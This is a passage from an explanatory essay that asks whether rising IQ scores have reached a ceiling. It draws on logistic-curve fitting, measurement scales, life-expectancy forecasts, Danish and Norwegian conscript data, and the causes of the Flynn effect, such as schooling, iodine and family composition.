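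Test scores have risen in something closer to a straight line, but that doesn't rule out a ceiling either, because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight. Between 30 and 70 percent of the ceiling, the yearly gain stays within 16 percent of its maximum. Flynn's observation around 2012 that American gains were continuing at the old rate was therefore weak evidence about how much further scores could rise.

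In some cases the early data contain no information about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, coincide until the lowest reaches 0.25, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level would fit all four. The paper also simulates an epidemic in a population split into two groups, one with 10 percent of the people and the other with 90 percent. Two versions of the simulation with very different levels of immunity produce the same number of cases for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Something similar could happen with test scores if the causes of the early gains, say better food, had little to do with the causes of later ones.

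To test how accurately the ceiling of an S-curve can be estimated from part of the curve, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling was under 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. If this method gave an estimate that a country's scores could rise by 40 points in total, the true figure could be anywhere from 32 to 48. At three points a decade, scores would take more than fifty years to cross that range.

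This is close to a best case, because the study assumes logistic growth, while nobody knows what curve real scores follow. Estimates get much worse when the data cover less of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that data from the early and middle stages are consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, some researchers trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint.

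Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low, a bias that Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, attributes to all fitting programs. To counter this, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the process behind the growth helps in estimating its ceiling. They took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, a range centred on the right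 answer. A single estimate would also be much less certain than the average of 500.

Although data from the flat part of a curve are far more informative about the ceiling than earlier data, a country whose scores have levelled off may have reached only the end of one step. Modis describes growth as a series of S-curves, each starting where the last one ended, and full-scale IQ gains did slow between 1935 and 1947 before speeding up again. He adds that an S-curve forecast holds only while the kinds of events that shaped the past data continue. For test scores, those would be the kinds of school reform and medical progress of the last century. Even a perfectly fitted ceiling would be only a forecast of where scores will settle if nothing of a new kind happens.

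### What the units can and cannot show

All of this takes the vertical axis for granted. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which means that the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), a paper on how to grade search engines, explains that the only changes an interval scale permits are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both, and changes of this kind can never turn a bent line into a straight one. An ordinal scale can be stretched or squeezed in any way that keeps the order.

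IQ scores rank people, but the size of an IQ point depends on the test publisher's questions and norm group, so the step from 100 to 110 may not be the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 140.

The imaginary country shows why this matters. Relabel each of its scores as

new score = −ln(1 − (old score − 100)/20)

The new scores keep the same order as the old ones, but 100 becomes 0, 112.6 becomes 1, 117.3 becomes 2 and 119.0 becomes 3. The curve that flattened is now a straight line that rises by one unit every 30 years without end, and the old limit of 120 corresponds to infinity on the new scale.

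*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the same point about AI using a real example, chess. In the model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year, its opponent stays the same, and there are no draws.

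| Years | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning flattens out below 100 percent. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, and Ord thinks it is unclear whether to call that progress linear or exponential.

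Item response theory has the same problem. The Rasch model has the same form as the chess model, with a question in place of the opponent, so ability in it is also a logarithm. Replacing ability with the corresponding odds would leave every prediction about the answers unchanged. Even whether the scale has a maximum can be a choice. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compares standard item response theory, in which ability has no maximum, with a scale that has one built in. On simulated tests, the two did almost equally well at recovering people's rank order (0.830 without a maximum, 0.831 with one) and their individual gains (0.855 without, 0.850 with).

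Stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it. If the median person today scores higher than the median person of 1950, that stays true on the stretched scale, and so does a finding that the median has stopped rising or begun to fall. The share of people above a fixed level also stays the same, as does the number of years a country took to get from one level to another. But the choice of scale can determine whether an average rises or falls, because stretching the top of the scale gives more weight to able people. This can happen when scores rise among the most able and fall among the least able, as Platt and colleagues found.

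Claims that compare the size of steps at different levels depend on the scale used to measure scores. Examples are that gains slowed as scores rose, that the top gained less than the bottom, that each extra year of school adds less than the one before, and that a population is already close to its ceiling. The claim that worldwide gains eased after 1976 also depends on the scale. But if scores fall at every level of a population, they fall on any scale.

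A ceiling remains on every scale only if some performance above it is possible. If some people perform at a level that the imaginary country's average never reaches, however much its conditions improve, then that average has a ceiling on every scale. But if no performance above 120 is possible, "ability approaches a limit" and "ability grows forever" can both describe the same facts. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its share of correct answers approaches 100 percent, while the average time between its mistakes grows without limit.

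### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy is a useful comparison because its units are clear and experts have been estimating its limit for about a century. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. But the life expectancy of non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 years in 1921, a figure Dublin did not have.

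In *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), Oeppen and Vaupel collected forecasts of a ceiling on life expectancy and found that the ceilings later broken had lasted an average of five years after publication. In 1990, Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than 35 further years without major breakthroughs against ageing, but Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

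Dublin explicitly based his estimate on the knowledge of his day and assumed no radical innovations. His figure was a limit for the medicine of 1928, and it would have been a mistake to treat it as a limit of the human body. Someone who reads 120 off the imaginary country's curve risks making the same mistake.

Oeppen and Vaupel also explained that life expectancy seemed to level off in particular countries because those that had lagged were finishing their catch-up and former leaders were falling behind. They therefore looked at the record, the life expectancy of women in whichever country was ahead at the time. If a limit were near, the record should have been rising more slowly. Instead, it had risen in a nearly straight line for 160 years, by almost three months a year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan.

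Critics soon questioned how straight the line was. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace had varied with the causes of progress, and that treating heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than defeating infections had. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, found further evidence of a slowdown when they studied 23 rich countries by year of birth. Among women born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, all six forecasting methods predict smaller gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years.

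Forecasts have been too pessimistic before, and some of these methods underestimated the gains of earlier generations. But much of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, smaller improvements in survival before the age of five account for 54 percent of it, and those up to the age of 20 account for 70 percent. Death rates at those ages are observed rather than forecast for every generation in the study. Child mortality can't fall below zero, so this is about as clear an example as one could find of a source of gains running out. Survival after the age of 60 accounts for only 5 percent of the slowdown, so the slowdown is poor evidence of a limit to old age.

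Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, repeated the comparison of leaders and laggards for 450 regions of Western Europe. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the average yearly gain in men's life expectancy fell from 101 days to 65. In the tenth of regions where men lived longest, it fell only from 90 to 77, while in the bottom tenth it fell from 129 to 59. They call the gains in the leading regions remarkably stable and conclude that longer lives remain possible. "Remarkably stable" describes the men's gains better than the women's, which fell by more than a quarter in the leading regions, from 60 days a year to 44.

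Olshansky still expects a limit. He attributes the slower gains in the longest-lived countries to medicine's failure so far to slow ageing itself, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. This too is a limit under existing treatments, and a drug that slowed ageing could move it. The broken ceilings are a good reason to distrust the next one that someone reads off a trend, but they don't prove that life expectancy can rise forever. Analysing the slowdown by age and region has helped most in this debate, and the total for any one country would have revealed much less.

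### Studies that could find a limit

For intelligence, the most direct study would randomly assign people to different doses of something that may raise ability, such as extra schooling or a nutrient, and plot their scores against the dose. Some doses would be higher than what most people now get.

Such a study would not have to be enormous to tell the two explanations of the imaginary country's curve apart. Suppose that after 90 years, researchers improve conditions for some people by a tenth as much as the country managed in its first 30 years. Those people should gain about 1.3 points if ability responds in proportion, and about 0.1 if it is nearing a limit of 120. With 2,500 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.4 points, small enough to distinguish the two predictions fairly reliably. A finding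 that the effect is merely smaller at higher scores would depend on the units of IQ, but a finding that the improvement has no effect on anyone would hold on any scale.

Researchers often can't assign conditions at random, since no one would withhold schooling from children for an experiment. Comparing siblings is a partial substitute. If a reform keeps a younger sister in school a year longer than her older sister, a difference in their scores is better evidence about schooling than a difference between strangers' scores, because the sisters share parents and much of their upbringing. But the test is more dated by the time the younger sister takes it, as it was for the younger brothers in Norway, so these studies need questions that both sisters answer and that have kept the same difficulty.

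The test must also have enough hard questions for the best performers. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* simulated a shortage of hard questions by keeping the test fixed while making the test-takers more able. As average ability rose by two units, the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2 to 7.4 percent, and the correlation between estimated and true rank among the top fifth fell from about 0.54 to 0.37. Two people who answer every question correctly have identical answer sheets, so no statistical method can rank them.

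To argue that the brain has reached a limit, and not just that one cause of higher scores has stopped helping, researchers would have to start with a group of people who already have good food, health care and schooling. They would then have to give the group more of several things at once and find no gain on questions the group still often gets wrong.

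## Have the causes of the gains run out?

Most people in rich countries already have good food, health care and schooling. The simplest explanation of the slowdown is that test scores rose as more people got these things, which can now raise scores little further. To judge this explanation, we need to know how much each cause contributed and whether rich countries could still get more from it. Psychologists are far from agreeing on the causes. *It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) lists more than a dozen plausible explanations of the Flynn effect, each with weaknesses.

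### Schooling

School teaches some of the knowledge that tests require. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, school may also improve reasoning and memory by giving pupils better strategies and making them use these abilities more than a job would. The effect is hard to measure because more able children tend to stay in school longer, so people with more schooling would score higher even if school taught them nothing.

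Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that try to get around this problem using three designs.

| Who is compared | Average age at the test | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier score but different amounts of schooling | 63 | 1.2 |
| People who did and did not have to stay longer because of a change in the law | 48 | 2.1 |
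| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

Studies of the changes in the law are the best guide to the Flynn effect, because the changes affected whole countries and the studies tested people as adults. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory school, and its municipalities made the change at different times. One study of this reform put the benefit at 3.7 points per extra year of school. The average for such studies is 2.1 points, or 1.4 after correcting for a possible preference among journals for large effects. The 5.2-point figure is less useful here because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the benefit lasts into adulthood.

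*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used a quite different method, with genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a substitute for random assignment. It estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, per year of schooling, which is close to the middle figure. But schooling may improve something narrower than general ability (*g*). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people from age 11 to age 70 and found that schooling was linked to better scores on specific skills, with no sign that it worked through *g*.

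Rich countries could still add a lot of schooling. Fewer than 40 percent of American adults were expected to graduate from college, according to *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*. But the added years would mostly be higher education, which may do little for test scores. Reforms of compulsory schooling affect people who would otherwise have left early, so studying them doesn't show what a university course does. The evidence on the effect of university comes mainly from the first design in the table, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether that effect is real.

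The problem is that a single test is imprecise. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110 and only one goes to university. The one who goes is more likely to have scored below their true ability on the first test. That person will tend to score higher the next time, whatever the university taught.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit of each extra year of schooling to shrink eventually, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this. The falling figures in the table don't show whether it does, because the studies' designs differ in much more than the stage of schooling. Within the law-change studies, the age at which pupils got their extra year made no detectable difference to the benefit. More schooling may have little left to add to scores, but there is much less evidence for this than for iodine.

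### Iodine and lead

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a fetus's brain depends on. The soil and water in parts of the United States contained little iodine, and in 1924 producers began adding it to salt. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) compared men born before and after the change, in places naturally poor and rich in iodine. They had no individual test scores, so they inferred ability from whether the army assigned a recruit to the Air Forces, which took men with higher scores. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population.

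Iodised salt is the clearest example of a cause of the gains that has run out. If it raised scores by 15 points in a quarter of the population, it added nearly four points to the national average, or a little over a decade of the Flynn effect. But its contribution ended too early to explain the recent slowdown, because American scores kept rising for half a century after the country had iodised its salt.

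Lead damages the developing brain. Researchers can't expose children to it at random, so they follow children from birth and compare those with more and less lead in their blood. These studies suggest a loss of a few IQ points at levels that were ordinary in American cities in the 1970s. Rich countries removed lead from petrol over the following decades, which should have made scores rise faster just when the gains were slowing. Cleaner air may therefore have hidden part of a slowdown that had other causes. Most children in these countries now have so little lead in their blood that removing the rest can't raise scores much further.

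### Food, infection and family size

Poor nutrition before and after birth reduces height, head size and test scores, and infections use up energy and nutrients that a growing child needs. Better nutrition and fewer infections are therefore plausible causes of the Flynn effect, but estimates of how much they contributed are weaker than those for schooling or iodine.

Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, studied more than a million and a half Danish men who appeared before a draft board, using height as a rough measure of childhood nutrition. Average height rose from 175 centimetres among men born in 1940 to 180 among those born in 1980, and the yearly averages of height and test scores correlated at 0.97. This doesn't show that better nutrition raised the scores, because almost any two things that rise steadily over the same 40 years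 will correlate about as strongly. Among individual men, the correlation was only 0.26, but that doesn't rule nutrition out either, because differences in height between individuals are mostly genetic. Hegelund and colleagues suggest that by the end of the period, nutrition had largely stopped producing further gains.

Smaller families are a less likely cause of the gains. The usual argument is that parents with fewer children have more time for each. In the Danish data, the correlation between family size and test scores was −0.75 across birth years but only −0.06 among individuals. Among men born between 1940 and 1958, the correlation across birth years was positive. Danish women had more children in the mid-1940s than in 1940, but the scores of the boys born then still rose. Pietschnig and Voracek's survey also found larger gains where fertility was higher. In any case, by 1980 Danish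 women had 1.5 children on average, so families could not shrink much further.

### Who gained in Denmark

If the gains came from removing disadvantages, people near the bottom should have gained most, and the rise should have slowed as fewer disadvantages remained. Denmark is a good place to check because its draft board has used the same 78 questions since 1957. *A long-term rise and recent decline in intelligence test performance* (Teasdale and Owen, 2005) uses results from more than half a million men, whose scores the draft board had sorted into nine bands. The table converts their averages to an IQ scale on which the men tested in 1959 average 100.

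| Year of test | Average | In the lowest two bands | In the highest two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 100.0 | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| 1969 | 103.1 | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 1979 | 106.4 | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| 1989 | 108.1 | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| 1998 | 109.4 | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| 2004 | 108.2 | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The share of very low scorers fell by more than four fifths, while the share of high scorers rose much less. Hegelund and colleagues found that the standard deviation shrank from 15 points among Danish men born in 1940 to 12.2 among those born in 1980. If scores were normally distributed in both groups, the 10th percentile rose by about 12 points and the 90th by about 5. These estimates are rough because the actual distribution became lopsided and IQ points may not be equal steps in ability. The test always left room for higher scores, so a shortage of hard questions is unlikely to explain the smaller gains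 at the top.

Denmark raised its minimum schooling over these decades and spent more on pupils who had fallen behind. Hegelund and colleagues report that the median length of education rose from 9 years for men born in 1940 to 11 years for men born in 1980. At 1.4 to 2.1 points per year of schooling, the two extra years would account for about 3 to 4 of the 9 points that Danish men gained. Better teaching, and better food for the worst-fed children, could plausibly account for much of the rest. By the 1990s few very low scorers were left to help, so further efforts of this kind could no longer raise the average much.

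The gains slowed less smoothly than later figures suggest. Hegelund and colleagues estimate gains of 3.8, 2.5, 1.3 and 0.3 points for successive decades of birth from the 1940s to the 1970s. But they had complete scores only for men born in 1940–1958 and 1987–2000, and drew a smooth curve across the gap. Teasdale and Owen found that the average rose by just over three points in each of the first two decades and by less than two in the third.

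The gains in Spain seem to resemble those in Denmark. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, Spanish children's average IQ rose 9.7 points over 30 years, with most of the gain in the lower half of the distribution and hardly any at the top.

### Where the predictions fail

American evidence fits much less well. Wai and Putallaz (2011), in *The Flynn effect puzzle*, examined about 1.7 million scores from children in the fifth to seventh grades between 1981 and 2010. The seventh-graders took the SAT and ACT, college entrance tests written for much older students, so even very able children found many of the questions hard. The top 5 percent gained about as fast as the general population, and the gains seemed to be continuing.

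Few of these children can have lacked iodine or food. If the gains came only from making up for such disadvantages, the top 5 percent should have gained very little. Someone who thinks the causes have run out could reply that the gains were concentrated in mathematics, and that schools may have started teaching able children more of it at a younger age. That is plausible, but it would mean that at least one cause was still raising scores in a rich country, among the children who already scored highest.

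Platt, Keyes and colleagues, in *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages*, found almost the reverse of the Danish pattern. They scored 10,073 American adolescents using norms from both 1989 and 2003. Among those with scores of 70 or below, scores had fallen by 4.9 points a decade, while among those with scores of 130 or above, they had risen by 3.5 points a decade.

There is some reason to doubt these two figures. The 1989 norm group included only 509 people aged 13 to 19, of whom about a dozen would normally score 70 or below, so the old norms are unreliable at both extremes. On those norms, 949 of the adolescents scored 70 or below, about four times as many as a normal distribution would predict. The low scores may reflect the norms or the test conditions more than any loss of ability.

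The same study also compared adolescents by family background, which avoids the extremes and is more informative. If poorer families were still catching up, their children should have gained more than others. But scores changed by only about a tenth of a point a decade among adolescents from both the poorest and the richest families. The number of siblings made no meaningful difference either.

The evidence from comparisons between countries is also mixed. According to the summary of Flynn and Shayer's 2018 article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Flynn effect in reverse does the rot start at the top?*, South Korea, which industrialised late, was gaining at twice the historic American rate. That is what exhaustion predicts. But Flynn and Shayer also found that the United States kept up its old rate through 2014, long after scores started to fall in Nordic countries of similar wealth.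 Gains differed considerably between rich countries even before the slowdown became widely known. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* lists fast gains in France, Japan and the Netherlands but only moderate ones in Britain, Ireland and Australia. Exhaustion explains Denmark well, but it leaves much of the variation between rich countries unexplained.

### How small changes can grow

The separate causes also seem to have rather small effects compared with gains of up to 20 IQ points in a generation. Twin studies make the gains harder to explain, because identical twins who grow up apart have very similar IQs as adults, so the environment seems to have little effect. On a standard calculation from such studies, the environment could explain the gains only if the average person today had better surroundings than 99.9 percent of the previous generation.

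*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) proposes a solution. A child born with a slight advantage in reading enjoys it more, reads more, gets into a better class and becomes better still. Twin studies therefore attribute to genes differences that came about partly through surroundings. Identical twins raised apart start with the same slight advantage, so they end up in similar surroundings even though they live in different homes.

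The same feedback can work across a whole society, because other people are a large part of anyone's surroundings. If schools or jobs make many people a little better at abstract reasoning, their colleagues, friends and children face more demanding conversations and tasks, and improve in turn. Flynn and Dickens call this the social multiplier.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how it works, with everything in IQ points above the starting level:

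average ability now = outside push + 0.8 × average ability one round earlier

The figure of 0.8 is only for illustration. Suppose better schools provide a lasting push of 4 points. Average ability is up by 4 points after the first round of feedback, 7.2 after the second, and 9.8 after the third. The increases keep shrinking, and the total approaches 20 points, five times the original push.

The outcome depends on whether the push stops growing or disappears. If schools stop improving but stay as good as they are now, ability keeps rising for a while and then levels off at 20 points. Scores would flatten even though neither schooling nor the brain had reached a limit. If the push then disappears, ability drops from that level to 16 points after one round, 12.8 after two and 6.6 after five. If the push only weakens from 4 points to 3, ability eventually falls by 5 points.

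Similarly, enrichment programmes often raise individual children's scores at first, but the benefit fades after the children leave and return to their old surroundings. In *What is g?*, Dickens (2016) contrasts this fading with the Flynn effect, which has raised scores at every age. Unlike children who leave a programme, a whole generation stays in its society.

The multiplier also means that studies of school reforms may underestimate the effect of schooling. They compare people who got an extra year with people who didn't, so they miss any benefit that both groups get from living in a society the better-educated group has helped to change.

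Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) supports the idea that people sort themselves into surroundings that match their IQ by pointing out that genes account for more of the differences in IQ as people grow older and choose more of their own surroundings. Rowe and Rodgers (2002), in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, objected that if abler people increasingly ended up in better surroundings, differences in IQ should have grown. Dickens and Flynn replied that the match between IQ and surroundings had not become much closer, so their model doesn't require the differences to grow. The Danish results are compatible with that reply, because a change that mainly helps weak pupils can narrow the gap between them and others even while feedback affects everyone.

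A more serious weakness is that the model leaves the outside push unspecified, and nobody has a good independent measurement of the multiplier. With a large enough multiplier, almost any small change in society could account for almost any rise or fall in scores. The model shows that large gains could have modest causes, but it can't be used to identify those causes.

### Why scores have fallen

If the causes of the gains ran out, scores could stop rising, but that alone wouldn't make them fall. The falls need another explanation, such as one of those causes reversing, a new harmful influence, or a change in the tests or in who takes them.

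Part of the Danish fall came from a change in how the test was given. Average scores dropped by one point between men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, as the draft board moved the test from paper to computers, and then stagnated. But the earlier fall, from 1998 to 2000, happened while the test was still on paper.

Teasdale and Owen suspected that a decline in schooling had lowered test scores. The share of young men attending academic upper-secondary schools rose from 38.9 percent in 1991 to 49.1 percent in 1998, then dropped to 44.3 percent in 2000. Test scores also peaked in 1998 and reached their low in 2000.

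Falling attendance doesn't fully explain the falling scores, though. Men who attended these schools scored 12 points higher than men who didn't, but much of that gap must reflect who gets into these schools. Even if the schools had caused all of it, a drop of 4.8 percentage points in attendance would have lowered the average score by only 0.6 points, and it fell by 1.4. Attendance then recovered almost completely by 2004, while scores barely moved. A social multiplier could explain some of the difference, but it would have had to act within two years and then have no effect when attendance recovered.

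Declines among high scorers are even harder to explain by the causes of the gains running out. Flynn and Shayer report steep losses among high scorers in Britain on three tests of how well children grasp basic scientific ideas, based on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget. These children were the least likely to have depended on remedial teaching or better food.

### What height shows about new causes

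Average adult height has also levelled off in some rich countries, after rising for more than a century. Height is easier to interpret than test scores because a centimetre is the same length in every generation. Once nearly all children have enough to eat and few serious infections, more food makes them heavier but hardly any taller.

That plateau is not a ceiling on human height. Well-fed populations still include people over two metres tall, and children whose pituitary gland makes too much growth hormone can grow far taller than any diet would make them. The hormone affects growth differently from food, so it can still add height after better food no longer does. Something similar may be able to raise intelligence, but we can't infer that from the example of height.

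The comparison with height works best for nutrition and infection, which affect both the body and the brain. It works less well for schooling. Height has no social multiplier, because tall people don't make their neighbours taller, and bone growth has no equivalent of learning a new way to reason.

Several of the causes removed some harm or shortage, so they were bound to run out even if ability could rise much further. Schooling is different because a country can always offer more of it or change how it teaches. If well-designed trials found that neither longer nor better teaching raised anyone's ability, that would be better evidence of a ceiling than the other causes running out, though only of a ceiling on what teaching can do. David Baker, who studies the effects of schooling, says in Penn State's *More school, more challenging assignments add higher IQ scores* that surroundings can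 raise people's abilities "up to unknown genetic limits".

One overlooked cause can make a large difference to intelligence, as iodine did in the United States. Adding iodine to salt in the 1920s raised scores by about 15 IQ points in an iodine-poor part of the country. In 1920, improving the schools there might have brought only modest gains, and an observer could have wrongly concluded that the children were close to their limit.

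## Could other trends hide a limit already reached?

Several unrelated trends can move a country's average score at once. If the questions keep the same difficulty,

change in average score = change in ability + change in familiarity with tests + change in who takes the test

Average scores show only the sum of all trends, so one trend can hide another. Take two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland. In Northland, ability never changes. Scores rise by three points a decade for 50 years as people get used to tests, then stop rising because everyone is used to them. In Southland, ability adds three points a decade throughout, but after 50 years a harmful trend, perhaps worse sleep, begins to take away three points a decade.

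| | Years 0–50 (points a decade) | Years 50–80 (points a decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Northland: ability | 0 | 0 |
| Northland: familiarity | +3 | 0 |
| **Northland: average score** | **+3** | **0** |
| Southland: ability | +3 | +3 |
| Southland: harmful trend | 0 | −3 |
| **Southland: average score** | **+3** | **0** |

Both countries' scores rise 15 points and level off in year 50, but neither country reached a limit then. If Northland has a limit, it was at that limit all along. Southland's ability is still rising, and after 80 years it is 24 points above where it began.

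Northland's kind of mask is more likely to produce a plateau, because familiarity levels off on its own. A harmful trend would produce one only if it cancelled the gains almost exactly, decade after decade. If it took away four points a decade, Southland's scores would fall by one, and if it took away two, they would rise by one.

### Familiarity and guessing

In *Changes in test-taking patterns over time*, Must and Must (2013) compared about 900 Estonian students tested in the mid-1930s with about 900 who took the same test in 2006. Averaged over the subtests, missing answers fell by one standard deviation, while right answers rose by 0.86 standard deviations and wrong answers by 0.30.

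Students who work faster and guess more will produce this pattern. Suppose a student in 1935 answers 20 of the 30 questions on a test and gets 16 right, while a student in 2006 answers 26 and gets 19 right. The second student scores three points higher but makes seven mistakes instead of four. If the six extra answers were blind guesses among four options, an average of 1.5 would be right, which is half of the gain.

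In *Speed and the Flynn Effect*, Must and Must (2018) found that the students of 2006 worked faster on all nine subtests they examined. It is hard to say whether this is a gain in ability. Solving the same problems in less time is a useful improvement, but the students may only have learned not to linger over hard questions, which would not make them better at reasoning.

Guessing can't explain the whole Estonian gain. In a study quoted by Thompson (2016), scores on a subtest of abstract concepts rose by 1.06 standard deviations even after an adjustment for guessing. That is about 16 IQ points in seven decades, or a little over two points a decade. But this is only one subtest, and guessing may have mattered more on others.

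Studies in which people retake a test show roughly how much practice can raise scores. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 174 samples from 122 studies. A second attempt typically adds around a quarter of a standard deviation, or about four IQ points, and scores stop rising after the third attempt. Even if the third attempt adds as much as the second, practice adds less than eight points in total, which is less than the Flynn effect adds in three decades.

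Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that practice gains and generational gains are both largest on tests that people can solve by learning a few rules. On this view, a generation could learn more than a few practice sessions teach, because school, games and computers exercise similar rules for years. But familiarity with a test's format can't be the main reason for the American gains that Flynn describes in Scientific American's *Solving the IQ Puzzle*. Over 55 years, children gained 24 points on Similarities, the subtest with questions like the one about the apple and the orange, and only about three on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information. Similarities questions have no unusual format to get used to, and they reward a habit of abstract classification that is also useful outside the testing room.

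Familiarity therefore probably added several points to the twentieth-century rise, and the end of that gain could explain part of the slowdown. Familiarity could have hidden a limit that was there throughout only if it accounted for nearly all of the rise.

### Who takes the test

An average can change even if no group's ability does. If a group that scores ten points below everyone else grows from 5 to 15 percent of test-takers, the average falls by one point. Migration can lower the average this way, because newcomers may have had less schooling or may take the test in a second language. Differences in family size can too, if parents with low scores have more children than parents with high scores.

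Some researchers have used differences in family size to argue that genetic potential has been declining for a long time. As Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, their reasoning is that better schools, food and health care raised scores by more than the genetic decline lowered them, and that the decline became visible once those improvements stopped raising scores.

Changes in who is tested can also make a population's scores appear to rise when they haven't. Cremieux's *The Other Type of Flynn Effect* describes an American survey that followed a fixed group of women and tested their children. Children born early in the survey had younger mothers than those born later, and women who have children young differ in many ways from those who wait. The children's scores rose with year of birth, but the rise disappeared when researchers compared children of the same mother.

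In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and his colleague Ole Rogeberg applied a similar comparison to Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that average scores rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

Full brothers have the same two parents, and younger brothers don't systematically inherit worse genes than older ones. If the national average fell because less able parents were having more children, younger brothers should not have scored lower, on average, than their older brothers. The same reasoning applies to parents' education and anything else that brothers share.

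The comparison needs several corrections. Younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones, whatever the year, and the size of this gap can change. A boy with a very high score also tends to have brothers who score closer to the average, because his score partly reflects luck they didn't share. After these corrections, the trends within and between families were almost identical.

| Men born | Yearly change within families | Yearly change between families |
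|---|---|---|
| 1962–1975 | +0.20 points | +0.18 points |
| 1975–1991 | −0.33 points | −0.34 points |

The match in the second period depends on the method. A simpler analysis of all the men also found a rise, a turning point and a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. One difficulty was that a growing number of men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. Bratsberg concludes that the real decline was larger than the decline in the raw averages. Leaving out the men without scores hid some of it, which is a composition effect in the opposite direction from the one the genetic theory requires.

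The study rules out a change in the mix of families as the main cause of either trend. It also largely rules out a direct effect of immigration, since it covered only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents. Immigration could still have affected these men indirectly, for example through their schools. The study doesn't distinguish between schools, media, health and other influences that change between brothers.

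Nordmo and colleagues later raised doubts about the Norwegian test. These doubts don't undermine this conclusion about families, but they weaken the claim that ability fell. A dated test lowers scores within families too, so the environmental change that caused the fall in scores may have made the test harder without changing the men's general ability.

Fertility data also indicate that changes in the makeup of the population had little effect on average scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. High scorers had children later but ended up with slightly more, mainly because so many of the lowest scorers had none. If every child had inherited its father's score, this pattern would have raised the average by 0.17 points a decade. The pattern also stayed stable across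 three decades of births, so it can't explain a turning point in scores.

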